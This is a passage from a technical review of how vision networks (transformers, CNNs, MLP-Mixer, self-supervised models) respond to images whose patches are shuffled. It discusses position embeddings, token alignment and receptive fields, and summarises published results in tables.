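The middle step only changes the order of the terms, because π(j) runs through every position once as j does. Each token therefore gets the same output as before, in its new place. The same is true of the step that transforms tokens one at a time, and so of any number of layers. The average at the end does not depend on order either:

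(1/n) Σᵢ z′ᵢ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ

The class token also sums over the same set of tokens, so the network gives exactly the same answer for the shuffled image.

Unlike a plain sum over patches, such a network is immune even though each token's output depends on all the others.

Position embeddings make a vision transformer sensitive to patch shuffling. In the intact image, the network receives xᵢ + pᵢ at position i, where xᵢ is the patch token and pᵢ is the position embedding. After the shuffle it receives x_π(i) + pᵢ, so each token keeps its content but is paired with the embedding for the wrong position. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* that this is equivalent to leaving the image intact and shuffling the position embeddings.

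### Grids that cut through tokens

The derivation fails if the patch boundaries do not line up with the token boundaries. At k = 4, a patch is 56 pixels wide, or 3.5 tokens, so in each direction some patches start at the edge of a token and others start halfway through one. If a shuffle changes a patch's alignment with the tokens in either direction, the network divides the patch differently and every token in it changes. On average, only a quarter of the 16 patches keep their alignment, and each of those preserves nine whole tokens, for a total of 36 out of 196. At k = 8, there are four possible alignments in each direction, so on average only one patch in 16 keeps its alignment, and it preserves one whole token.

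| k | Patch side (pixels) | Patch side (tokens) | Tokens with unchanged content, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 | 7 | 196 |
| 4 | 56 | 3.5 | 36 |
| 7 | 32 | 2 | 196 |
| 8 | 28 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 14 | 16 | 1 | 196 |

The grids k = 2, 7 and 14 align with the tokens, but k = 4 and 8 do not. An aligned shuffle tests how the network uses position, while a misaligned one also gives it almost entirely new tokens. A curve through k = 2, 4, 8 and 14 therefore combines results from two different tests.

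### DeiT compared with ResNet-50

Naseer and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and DeiT, a family of transformers with tokens 16 pixels wide, on shuffled ImageNet validation images. The small version, DeiT-S, has about as many weights as ResNet-50. They report that the DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than ResNet-50, but they show the accuracies only in a plot. A DeiT without position embeddings still classified intact images reasonably well and withstood shuffling better than a DeiT with them. They conclude that position embeddings add only limited information about an image's structure, and they attribute the transformers' tolerance to attention, which can adapt to the content of each image.

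The DeiT curves also have a peak at k = 14, the finest grid that does not split any tokens. Shuffling at k = 14 preserves the layout no better than shuffling at k = 8, so the recovery must come from the tokens being whole again, as Naseer and colleagues explain. For the version without position embeddings, the result at k = 14 follows from the derivation and would hold whatever the network had learned.

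Qin and colleagues measured how much it matters whether the shuffled patches align with the transformer's tokens. They tested a ViT-B, a transformer with 86 million weights trained on about 14 million images, which scored 84.1% on intact ImageNet photographs. It scored 57.8% with patches 32 pixels (two tokens) wide and 32.9% with patches 24 pixels (one and a half tokens) wide. On a 384-pixel image, the size used in the last stage of training, these patches form grids of k = 12 and k = 16, both of which break nearly all the joins between neighbouring patches. Most of the 25-point difference is therefore probably due to the altered tokens. A comparable CNN scored 9.2%, so the transformer kept a large advantage even without alignment.

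Differences in training could explain some of DeiT's advantage over ResNet-50. DeiT models learn from heavily altered images, while this ResNet-50 did not. In another test, Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-pixel square. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%, although the object's layout was intact. This suggests that the ResNet-50 was weak on unusual images in general, and it may have failed on shuffled images for the same reason.

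When Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT on Stylized-ImageNet, it lost its advantage and withstood shuffling only as well as a ResNet-50 trained on the same images, or less well. These DeiT models followed shape in about nine out of ten cue conflicts. Removing texture from the training images may have made them depend more on layout. But the researchers also switched off the usual image alterations for these models, because the alterations made training on stylised images unstable, and this change could also explain the result.

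### Changing only the image alterations

Lee and colleagues kept the networks the same and changed how the training images were altered. They compared ConvNeXt, a modern CNN that starts by dividing the image into separate squares, with Swin, a transformer that processes the image in local windows. They trained a tiny and a small version of each in the standard way and again with Patch Mixing, which replaces some squares of a 7 × 7 grid with squares from another photograph. If 30% of the squares come from the second photograph, the label becomes 70% the first class and 30% the second. They kept the other alterations except one that erases random rectangles.

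They then shuffled test images at k = 2, 4, 8 and 14. The gap between the two kinds of ConvNeXt grew as the grid became finer and reached more than 20 points. On intact images, both tiny versions scored 82.1%, and the small versions scored 83.1% and 83.2%. The small ConvNeXt trained with Patch Mixing nearly matched the ordinary Swin of the same size on shuffled images. Patch Mixing also consistently improved Swin in this test, although it made little difference to Swin in most of the others.

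This result weakens the case for attributing the transformers' advantage to attention, since a CNN gained most of that advantage from a change in its training images. Lee and colleagues conclude that Patch Mixing makes a CNN less reliant on spatial structure, but the squares that remain from the first photograph stay where they were, so the training never makes their arrangement unreliable. A narrower explanation is that Patch Mixing familiarises the network with straight false edges and unrelated neighbouring squares, which shuffled images also contain. Much of the ordinary ConvNeXt's loss may have come from its unfamiliarity with these features.

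### Training without position embeddings

Position embeddings do not seem essential for recognising objects in ordinary photographs. In *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-B on ImageNet three times, changing only the position embeddings. Its accuracy was 82.7% with fixed sinusoidal embeddings, 82.8% with learned embeddings and 81.2% with none.

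The derivation implies that the network without embeddings would also score 81.2% on images shuffled at k = 2, 7 or 14. Even the best BagNet, which also ignores arrangement, is far less accurate. The two networks differ in more than one way, but the comparison shows that a network can ignore the positions of its squares and still be accurate if it can combine their contents freely.

The contents of the tokens matter far more than their positions. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks on images after swapping pairs of pixels, using the same swaps for every image. With 25,000 swaps, which moved almost every pixel, accuracy fell by 25.2 points to 57.6%. They suggest that part of this loss occurs because the network applies the same weights to every token, while the swaps give each token a different mixture of pixels.

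A network that ignores token positions could still use the layout of the image. A contour that leaves one token usually continues in the next, so the network could in principle work out from the tokens' contents which ones were neighbours, as a person does with a jigsaw puzzle. It could do this equally well for a shuffled image, so its accuracy would stay the same even if it relied on the reconstructed layout, and patch shuffling would not detect this use of global structure.

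Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, found that tokens from nearby parts of an image had similar internal vectors even in networks without position embeddings. Training changed how this similarity developed from layer to layer, but untrained networks had much of it too, as expected, because neighbouring patches of a photograph tend to look alike. The finding is compatible with networks reconstructing patch positions from image content, but does not establish that they do.

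Position embeddings also seem to add little to some tasks that require more spatial detail. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled images, on dividing photographs into labelled regions. The standard version scored 0.762 on a measure of overlap with the correct regions, and a version without position embeddings scored 0.757.

### What happens when a trained network gets the wrong positions

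A network trained with position embeddings may depend on them even if another network can do without them. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) tests this in a trained ViT-B by isolating the features in each token's vector that carry its position, then swapping them at the input to the second layer while leaving the rest of the vector unchanged.

The edit itself might lower accuracy, so the experiment includes a control that swaps these features between two images at the same position, which leaves every token with the right position. Over 5,000 images, accuracy was 80.84% in the control and 56.04% when the features came from other positions in the same image. Across versions of the experiment, the control swap lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and the wrong positions lowered it by 25 to 32. With the wrong positions, the network labelled a coffee pot as a water jug, and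 it labelled a chiton (a kind of shellfish) as velvet.

This is strong evidence that an ordinary transformer uses position, because the edit adds no false edges and cuts through no local features. It is consistent with the small drop in performance from training without position embeddings, since a network trained that way learns to rely on the contents of the tokens, while one trained with the embeddings learns to use position as well. Attention can also work without depending on the contents of the tokens. Jelassi and colleagues built a transformer whose attention weights depend only on position, and it performed about as well as an ordinary one on ImageNet.

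False positions may also do more harm than missing ones. Of the first 64 test images, the unedited ViT-B classified 54 correctly. It classified 39 correctly when the position features were set to zero and 35 when they came from other places. The difference of four images is small, but in the larger sample, accuracy also fell more when the features were swapped (24.8 points) than when they were erased (15.1 points), each relative to its own control. Because patch shuffling supplies false positions, the drop in accuracy it causes may overstate how much a network gains from the true ones.

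### Shuffled images as negative examples

Qin and colleagues regard a transformer's accuracy on shuffled images as a fault. Their ViT-B often assigned the original class with high confidence to images that they consider unrecognisable to people. They infer that the model relies on features that do not indicate the class to a person.

To test whether these features are dependable, they trained a ViT-B only on shuffled images and tested it on intact ones. It scored 79.1% on ImageNet, 5 points below the ordinary network. On ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, paintings and other renditions of the same kinds of objects, it scored 17 points lower, a loss of nearly half the ordinary network's accuracy. The features that survive shuffling are evidently enough for photographs like those in the training set but carry over poorly to other kinds of pictures.

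They then used shuffled images as negative examples, which a network should not classify with confidence. For every training image they made a shuffled copy and minimised

L = L_label + λ · L_negative

L_label is the usual penalty on the intact image, and λ, usually 1.5, sets the weight of the new term. In the simplest version, with K classes,

L_negative = −(1/K) Σ_c log P(c | shuffled image)

This loss is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. Another version, the distance loss, is lower when the network gives the intact image and its shuffled copy very different probabilities. The patches were 32 pixels wide in the first stage of training and 64 in the second, so the cuts always followed the edges of the tokens.

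The table shows results for a ViT-B pretrained on about 14 million images. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that fool many classifiers, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs. The last column shows the share of texture answers in the cue-conflict test. All figures are percentages.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
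| Ordinary | 84.4 | 28.7 | 67.2 | 38.7 | 57.5 |
| Equal probabilities | 84.5 | 29.9 | 67.7 | 38.9 | 56.4 |
| Distance loss | 84.5 | 29.7 | 68.0 | 39.6 | 54.7 |

The gains are small but mostly consistent across the settings tested. In one exception, the distance loss with shuffled images lowered the ImageNet-R score by 0.4 points for a network trained on the smaller ImageNet collection.

Qin and colleagues report that their negative training reduced accuracy on shuffled images to nearly the level of guessing, which they describe as behaving more like people. Yet accuracy on intact images hardly changed, and the share of texture answers fell by less than 3 points. The new term rewards a network for detecting that an image has been shuffled, which it may be able to do from mismatched edges between tokens. It can then withhold an answer on shuffled images and classify intact ones much as before.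 A network can therefore lose almost all its accuracy under shuffling while shifting only slightly towards shape.

### Robustness or a failure to use structure

Other researchers treat accuracy on shuffled images as a strength. *CODI* (2026) introduces a method for training transformers without labels and includes patch shuffling among its robustness tests. It presents the method's slight but consistent advantage at several grid sizes as a point in its favour. Naseer et al. and Lee et al. also treat tolerance of shuffling as a form of robustness.

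Qin and colleagues' objection depends partly on their claim that people cannot recognise the shuffled images, which they illustrate with examples but do not test. Parikh's participants could often recognise jumbled photographs, although they had only a few categories to choose from. A network that identifies a dog from its fur and one eye may be using evidence that people would also accept. The poor results on ImageNet-R support the objection better, because they show that relying on such evidence alone makes networks perform worse in practice.

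Mannes found a similar weakness in small transformers trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Networks without position embeddings were completely immune to an aligned shuffle, but they kept only about 34% of their accuracy under heavy JPEG compression, which destroys fine detail and preserves the coarse layout. Networks with position embeddings kept between 57% and 70%. But networks that had embeddings and were trained on a new random order of tokens at every step did no better than those without embeddings. A stable link between position and content apparently helps when the content is hard to make out.

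Tolerance of shuffling should be most useful when something hides part of an object, because the network then has only fragments to work with. Lee and colleagues tested this by pasting unrelated objects over 10 to 30% of each ImageNet photograph. Patch Mixing raised the tiny ConvNeXt's accuracy from 47.6% to 48.9%, a small gain compared with its improvement on shuffled images, which reached 20 points or more. Similar accuracy on shuffled images did not reliably mean similar accuracy on partly hidden objects. The ConvNeXt trained with Patch Mixing had nearly matched the ordinary tiny Swin under shuffling, but Swin scored 56.5% on the photographs with pasted objects. On photographs of real objects behind wooden blocks and cardboard, the same ConvNeXt was slightly ahead of Swin, at 42.6% to 41.9%.

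## Networks trained on shuffled images, with and without labels

In the standard patch-shuffling test, a network is trained on intact photographs and tested on shuffled ones, so its accuracy depends on what information the trained network uses. If researchers also shuffle the training images, accuracy depends on what a network can learn without the original arrangement. A network that relies on outlines may fail the standard test, while another of the same design, trained on shuffled images from the start, may learn to use fur and eyes and do well.

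### One order for all images, or a new order for each

Some experiments choose one random patch order and apply it to every image, so the top-left patch might always move to the bottom right. This changes only which patches are neighbours. It destroys no information, because anyone who knew the order could restore the images.

Other experiments use a new patch order for each image. A patch's position then gives no information about where it was in the original image, though its contents may still provide clues.

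A fixed order should make no difference to a fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel. Write x for the list of pixels, W for the weights and P for the rearrangement. The first layer computes Wx. If its weights were WPᵀ instead, it would compute the same thing from the rearranged image:

(WPᵀ)(Px) = Wx

Training starts from random weights and treats all pixels alike, so it is as likely to reach WPᵀ on rearranged images as W on intact ones. This does not hold for a CNN, because its small grids of weights can only combine neighbouring pixels.

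*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) compares a CNN similar to VGG-16 with a fully connected network made from the CNN's last layers. Ivan rearranged the individual pixels of all training and test images in the same fixed order. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Images | CNN, intact | CNN, rearranged | Fully connected, intact | Fully connected, rearranged |
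|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

The CNN did slightly worse on rearranged images than its last layers did alone. A CNN with more widely spaced weights, which can combine distant pixels, reached 62% on the rearranged CIFAR-10 images.

Ivan then shuffled whole patches of the 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, again using the same rearrangement for every image. The CNN's accuracy fell as the patches shrank from 16 pixels wide to one, and the drop was already considerable at k = 4, where patches are 8 pixels wide. The likely cause is that the CNN's bias towards combining neighbouring pixels no longer suits the images. Missing information cannot explain the drop, because a fixed rearrangement removes none.

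### MLP-Mixer

Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, ran a similar experiment on a much larger scale. Mixer divides an image into 196 tokens of 16 by 16 pixels, as a vision transformer does, but uses no attention. One kind of layer transforms each token separately. The other combines the tokens, using a separate weight for each position:

U = X + W₂ σ(W₁ N(X))

X is a table with one row per token, N normalises each row, σ is a non-linear function, and W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. If a fixed shuffle turns X into PX, replacing W₁ with W₁Pᵀ and W₂ with PW₂ changes the output from U to PU, which has the same rows in the new order. The network averages all the rows at the end, so its prediction stays the same. Every Mixer for intact images therefore has an equally accurate counterpart for images whose patches are shuffled in any fixed order.

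Mixer and a ResNet-50 were trained on about 300 million images, then tested by how well a simple classifier could use their features after learning from five examples of each ImageNet class. When the patches were rearranged at k = 14 and the pixels within each patch were also rearranged, using the same orders for every image, Mixer's training curve matched its curve on intact images exactly, while ResNet-50's accuracy dropped significantly. Because both patches and pixels were rearranged, ResNet-50's drop does not show the effect of patch order alone. When pixels were moved freely across the whole image, Mixer lost about 45% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 about 75%. Mixer applies the same weights to the pixels of every token, so it cannot adapt when each token contains a different mixture of pixels.

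A Mixer trained on intact images can still lose accuracy when test images are shuffled, even though it learns equally well from any fixed patch order. W₁ gives each position its own weight, so shuffling a test image pairs those weights with the wrong tokens. The same shuffle would not affect a vision transformer without position embeddings. Ordinary transformers, like Mixer, learn equally well from any fixed order. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* found that a vision transformer reached about 37.5% on ImageNet whatever the order of its tokens, while the accuracy of Mamba, which scans tokens in sequence, depended on the order.

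### Contrastive learning on shuffled images

The networks so far learned from labels. Self-supervised learning does without them, and contrastive learning, one of its main forms, works like this:

1. Make two altered versions of a photograph, by cropping a random part of it, enlarging the crop, and sometimes mirroring it or changing its colours.
2. Convert each version into a vector with the network.
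3. Adjust the weights so that the two vectors become more alike, and less like the vectors of other photographs.

MoCo, a widely used contrastive method, minimises

L = −log [exp(q · v₊ / τ) / Σᵢ exp(q · vᵢ / τ)]

where q is the vector of one version and v₊ that of the other. The sum covers v₊ and the stored vectors of several thousand other images, and τ controls how strongly the loss penalises close matches with them. Some related methods, such as BYOL and DINO, need no comparison with other images. After this "pre-training", researchers usually freeze the network and train a simple classifier on its vectors, this time with labels.

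*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) tested how much accuracy such methods lose when the pre-training images are shuffled. The researchers rearranged the patches of every CIFAR-10 image into the same order, trained a ResNet-18 with each method, and then trained and tested the classifier on images shuffled the same way. For comparison, they scrambled the pixels within each patch and left the patches in place. The table gives each method's accuracy when trained and tested on intact images, then the percentage of that accuracy lost when the images were altered.

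| Pre-training | Intact (%) | Patches moved, k = 4 | Patches moved, k = 8 | Pixels scrambled, k = 4 | Pixels scrambled, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 89.53 | 15.0 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| MoCo v2 | 88.73 | 24.3 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 13.3 |
| BYOL | 88.39 | 23.7 | 31.4 | 29.1 | 15.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 88.89 | 23.1 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 15.3 |
| DINO | 84.75 | 24.2 | 34.1 | 30.9 | 18.6 |

Shuffling the patches reduced accuracy more for all four self-supervised methods than for training with labels. The gap persisted with longer training and was far larger than the variation between repeated runs of MoCo. It was even wider on 100 ImageNet classes. At k = 4, the network trained with labels reached about 65% accuracy and MoCo about 35%, compared with 77% and 74% on intact images.

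The paper suggests that a large drop in performance may mean that a method learns from the information the change destroyed. If so, contrastive learning seems to depend more than labelled training on the arrangement of an image. But the contrastive methods also tended to drop more when the pixels within patches were scrambled, and a special dependence on global structure would not explain that, because this scrambling preserves the overall layout.

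### Cropping before or after the shuffle

The researchers suspected that shuffling interferes with cropping. Suppose that k = 4 and a crop covers a quarter of the picture. A crop of an intact photograph might contain a dog's head and shoulders, while a crop of a shuffled one contains pieces from scattered places, perhaps an ear, some grass, a paw and a strip of sky. MoCo has to learn to match this crop to a second one that contains other scattered pieces.

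Cropping also removes the advantage of a fixed order. Crops differ in position and size, so the seams between patches fall in different places, and a given position in the network's input no longer corresponds to a fixed position in the photograph.

If the crop comes before the shuffle, the crop contains a coherent part of the photograph, and the shuffle rearranges it the same way every time. The researchers retrained MoCo with the crop first. The table compares the percentage of accuracy each network lost. MoCo's scores in the table come from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar training images, so its accuracy on intact images is lower than before. The networks trained with labels also trained for longer.

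| Training on CIFAR-10 | Intact (%) | Lost, k = 4 | Lost, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo, shuffled then cropped | 82.55 | 20.7 | 27.9 |
| MoCo, cropped then shuffled | 82.55 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Labels, shuffled then cropped | 92.23 | 12.0 | 22.7 |
| Labels, cropped then shuffled | 92.23 | 6.8 | 12.6 |

Cropping images before shuffling them removed about 70% of MoCo's loss at k = 4 and 60% at k = 8. It also helped the network trained with labels, but by less, so MoCo was no longer at a disadvantage. The researchers moved mirroring and colour changes before the shuffle too, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of cropping. Colour changes that treat all pixels alike have the same effect before or after shuffling, so mirroring is the only other possible cause of the improvement.

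Both versions used the same MoCo objective and the same fixed patch order, but the loss at k = 4 fell from 20.7% to 6.0%. Most of the original loss therefore came from the training procedure, which makes it poor evidence that contrastive learning relies on shape. MoCo's loss from scrambled pixels at k = 4 also fell, from 27.8% to 5.4%, so the conflict with cropping was not specific to global structure.

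A test with a small vision transformer supports the same conclusion. Its tokens were 4 pixels wide, so a k = 4 shuffle of CIFAR-10 images moved whole tokens, and its learned position embeddings could in principle have adapted to the fixed order. It still lost 13.1% of its accuracy when trained with labels and 15.0% when trained with MoCo v3, the version of MoCo for transformers. The images were apparently again shuffled before cropping, which would explain why the embeddings did not compensate.

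The networks trained on shuffled images did poorly on intact ones. After pre-training at k = 4, accuracy on intact CIFAR-10 images was 32% lower than normal for the network trained with labels and 43% lower for MoCo. At k = 8, both lost about 60%. Qin and colleagues' transformer, which was also trained only on shuffled images, lost 5 points on intact ones, but it was trained on much larger photographs.

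### Shuffling after self-supervised training

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* also tested networks already trained on intact ImageNet photographs. These included MAE, a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. The researchers froze the networks and shuffled images from smaller datasets. The table gives the percentage of accuracy each transformer lost at k = 4. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has 100.

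| Network | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, labels | 10.0 | 32.0 | 48.7 |
| DeiT, labels | 5.8 | 23.2 | 36.3 |
| DINO | 3.7 | 19.3 | 32.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 6.8 | 21.7 | 35.5 |
| MAE | 20.1 | 20.5 | 30.8 |

DINO lost less accuracy than both networks trained with labels on all three datasets, but the other results were mixed. MAE lost the most on STL-10 and the least on CIFAR-100, and it was much less accurate than the others on intact images. Contrastive networks were not always more robust to patch shuffling than networks trained with labels. Among ResNet-50s on STL-10 at k = 4, one trained with labels lost 16.3%, compared with 17.7% for BYOL and 24.1% for SimCLR, another contrastive method. The paper's conclusion that contrastive networks are generally more robust is based on averages that also include changes in brightness and scrambled pixels.

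These figures also differ from those of a standard patch-shuffling test, in which a classifier trained only on intact images has to recognise shuffled ones. Here, the classifier compared each shuffled test image with labelled training images that had apparently been shuffled in the same order, so it could adapt to the shuffling.

Tolerance of shuffling can also change for reasons that have little to do with shape. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on intact CIFAR-10 images with labels and added a small term to the loss that spreads the images' vectors out more evenly. Accuracy on shuffled images at k = 4 rose from 39.7% to 44.3%, while accuracy on intact images stayed at 94.2%. They suggest that ordinary labelled training squeezes the vectors of each class too closely together.

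In *Learning to Perceive "Where"*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used shuffled images to test whether self-supervised networks capture spatial relations. They cut ImageNet photographs into nine squares (k = 3) and rearranged them in one of 1,000 preset orders. A small additional network had to identify the order from the vectors of the separate squares. It was right for 88.5% of images with DINO, 78.0% with MAE and 69.9% with MoCo v3, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Choosing among 1,000 preset orders is much easier than choosing among all 362,880 possible ones, but the contents of large patches evidently reveal a lot about where they belong. Shuffling each image in a new order therefore does not necessarily destroy all information about its layout.

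Shen and colleagues measured recognition only after putting the squares back in the predicted order. Neither their study nor the 2022 one tested how a finished classifier based on MoCo, MAE or DINO performs when only the test images are shuffled. The *CODI* study, however, includes patch shuffling among its tests of transformers trained without labels.

### Identifying where a picture came from

In some tasks, a network can learn nearly everything it needs from small patches. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained networks to tell which of three large collections an image came from. The networks reached 82% accuracy on intact images. Shuffling individual pixels reduced accuracy to 58.5% with one fixed order and 52.2% with a new order for each image, so keeping the order fixed added about 6 points. When 16-pixel patches were shuffled instead,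 accuracy was close to 82% again, and for larger patches it was almost the same with either kind of order.

*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* applied this method to pictures made by four image generators: HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. All four received the same prompts, one for each ImageNet class. For each patch size, the researchers trained a separate ResNet-50 to identify which generator made a picture. They trained it on pictures of 800 classes and tested it on shuffled pictures of the other 200, so it could not succeed by memorising what each generator produces for a particular prompt.

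| Patch size (pixels) | k | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 100.00 |
| 32 | 7 | 99.43 |
| 16 | 14 | 97.02 |
| 8 | 28 | 92.49 |

Guessing would give 25%. The study does not specify whether each picture's patches were put in a new order, but either way a generator must leave traces in very small regions. A small network given only texture measurements, and no shuffled image, reached 99.76%.

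The layout of the pictures also differed between generators. A ResNet-50 given only the objects' silhouettes, in their original positions, identified the correct generator 59.5% of the time. The networks trained on shuffled pictures evidently did not need information about layout.

High accuracy after training on shuffled images can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) trained CNNs on scrambled versions of several datasets, with tiles 1, 16 or 32 pixels wide. Accuracy was usually well above chance, reaching about 20% on Coil-20, a collection of 20 objects, where guessing gives 5%. The study takes this as a sign that the datasets are biased and the networks had learned irrelevant patterns. That is plausible for single pixels, but a tile 32 pixels wide can contain a real part of the object, such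 as a handle or an eye.

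## What shuffling changes inside the network

Accuracy measures only whether the highest-scoring class is correct. When a photograph is shuffled, a network may lose most of its evidence for "dog" and still classify it as "dog", or lose very little and change its classification. Measurements inside the network can distinguish these cases and help find the layers where the arrangement of the image begins to matter.

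### What to measure besides accuracy

The simplest addition is the probability that the network gives to the true class. A classifier turns its scores S into probabilities with

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σᵢ exp(S(i))

Zhang and Zhu print these probabilities for an example image at several grid sizes. Probabilities show gradual losses that accuracy misses, but the same loss of evidence can change them by very different amounts. With two classes, the probability depends only on how far one score leads the other. If shuffling cuts the lead by 2, the probability falls from 0.993 to 0.953 when the lead starts at 5, but from 0.731 to 0.269 when it starts at 1. A very confident network can therefore look less sensitive to shuffling than it is.

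Researchers can also compare a single unit's activation on the intact and shuffled images, but they have to account for the patches having moved. Suppose an ear detector has an activation of 8 at the top left of the intact image and 8 at the bottom right of the shuffled one. It has responded to the ear in the same way, but a position-by-position comparison would show a large change in both corners. Researchers can avoid this by putting the shuffled image's activation map back in the original order before comparing, or by comparing only the average of each map.

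For a whole layer, a common measure is cosine similarity. If h is the list of activations for one image and h′ the list for another, then

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when no unit is active in both. This comparison works only within one network, because unit 5 in one network does not correspond to unit 5 in another. To compare networks, researchers use representational similarity analysis. They run the same images through both networks, make a table for each network of how much its responses to each pair of images differ, and compare the tables. Neuroscientists had already used the method to compare brain areas, individuals and species, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes.

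### Average pooling and the seams

Researchers call the averaging step at the end of ResNet-50 and many other CNNs global average pooling. Write Fⱼ(x) for the activation of feature j at position x, N for the number of positions, w for the weights of the final layer and b for its constants. The score for class c is

S(c) = Σⱼ w(c, j) · [(1/N) Σₓ Fⱼ(x)] + b(c)

Both steps are sums, so their order can change:

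S(c) = (1/N) Σₓ [Σⱼ w(c, j) Fⱼ(x) + b(c)] = (1/N) Σₓ s(c, x)

Here s(c, x) is the score that class c would get from the activations at position x alone. In both a ResNet-50 and a BagNet, the class score is exactly the average of these local scores.

Now shuffle the image, and suppose that the cuts line up with the steps in which the network moves across it. A position x inside a patch then has a counterpart x′ in the patch's new place. If the receptive field at x lies entirely within the patch, its contents have not changed, so the local score at x′ equals the old one at x. These terms cancel, which leaves

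S_shuffled(c) − S_intact(c) = (1/N) Σ_{x ∈ B} [s_shuffled(c, x′) − s_intact(c, x)]

where B is the set of positions whose receptive fields extend beyond their patch. Shuffling can change a class score only through units whose receptive fields cross a seam. (A receptive field that extends past the border of the picture also counts, because the network fills the space outside with zeros, and the patch may have moved to the middle.) If the cuts do not line up with the network's steps, units deep inside a patch also receive slightly shifted contents. The positions in ResNet-50's last map are 32 pixels apart, so a grid of k = 7 lines up with them and grids of k = 2, 4 and 8 do not.

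For a BagNet with 17-pixel windows, B is a small part of the image at k = 2. For ResNet-50, whose last units have receptive fields larger than the image, B includes all 49 positions, so the equation sets no limit on how much the score can change. The actual change depends on how strongly those units respond to pixels on the far side of a seam.

### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

The receptive fields described so far are theoretical, meaning they include every pixel that could influence a unit. The effective receptive field includes only the pixels that influence the unit appreciably. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, so the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

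The influence follows a bell curve because pixels near the center of the receptive field have more routes through the network than pixels near the edge. With three layers of three-by-three grids, the receptive field is seven pixels wide. In one dimension, those seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the unit at the top. In two dimensions, there are 729 routes, of which 49 (7 × 7) start at the central pixel and one starts at each corner. If all the weights were equal, the nine central pixels would have about half of the total influence, despite making up less than a fifth of the field.

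The weights in a trained network are not all equal, so researchers measure the effective field. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes the usual method: calculate how strongly each pixel affects a unit, then add up the positive effects over many images. The 2017 study also found that in some deep CNNs the effective field starts small and grows during training. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore have effective fields of different sizes, depending on their training.

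A seam near the edge of a large receptive field may affect the unit far less than one through the middle. But the measured field describes the response to small changes in ordinary photographs. A strong false edge is a large change, so it may affect the unit more than the measurement suggests.

### Swapping patches inside a detector's box

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a probability. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) used these probabilities to test whether a detector relies on local texture. They had collected 7,934 unaltered photographs on which the detector, EfficientDet-D7, made confident mistakes, such as labelling a shark as an aeroplane. To find out why, they swapped a random patch in each detected box with another patch from the same box, three times per object. They then matched the detector's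 new boxes to the old ones by overlap and recorded how much the probability changed. They repeated the whole procedure ten times, on their own photographs and on MSCOCO, a standard collection for testing detectors.

Lau and colleagues plot the changes by class and describe the reduction as modest. In one example, the detector still identified a shark as an aeroplane after the swaps. They conclude that the detector relies on texture and small parts, and that a shark's fin resembles an aeroplane's tail closely enough to cause the error.

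The surroundings, which the swaps left intact, probably do not explain the stability. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of objects with beaches, roads or sky, the probabilities from another detector also changed little. A bigger problem is that much of the object may have stayed in place, because three swaps move at most six patches and the paper does not give the patches' size. The researchers say that the shape alone was barely recognisable afterwards, but they did not test this on people. The predictions for their own photographs also started with probabilities above 0.8, where even a sizeable loss of evidence may barely lower the probability. Finally, they averaged absolute changes, which does not distinguish rises from falls.

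The test compares two sets of photographs using one trained detector. It suggests that the detector can tolerate some local rearrangement, but doesn't show what effect training has.

### Shuffling the feature maps

A researcher can let the first layers process the intact image and then shuffle their output. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020) did this in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* to find out how many layers of a CNN need spatial information. Before a convolutional layer, they moved the values in each activation map to random positions, using a separate random order for each map and drawing new orders every time the network ran. For comparison, they left the positions unchanged and shuffled the order of the maps, so that the next layer might receive the ear detector's output in place of the wheel detector's.

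Most of the networks learned with the shuffling in place. The table shows VGG-16's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 with shuffling in the last 30% of its convolutional layers.

| Trained with | Tested without shuffling | Tested with positions shuffled | Tested with maps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
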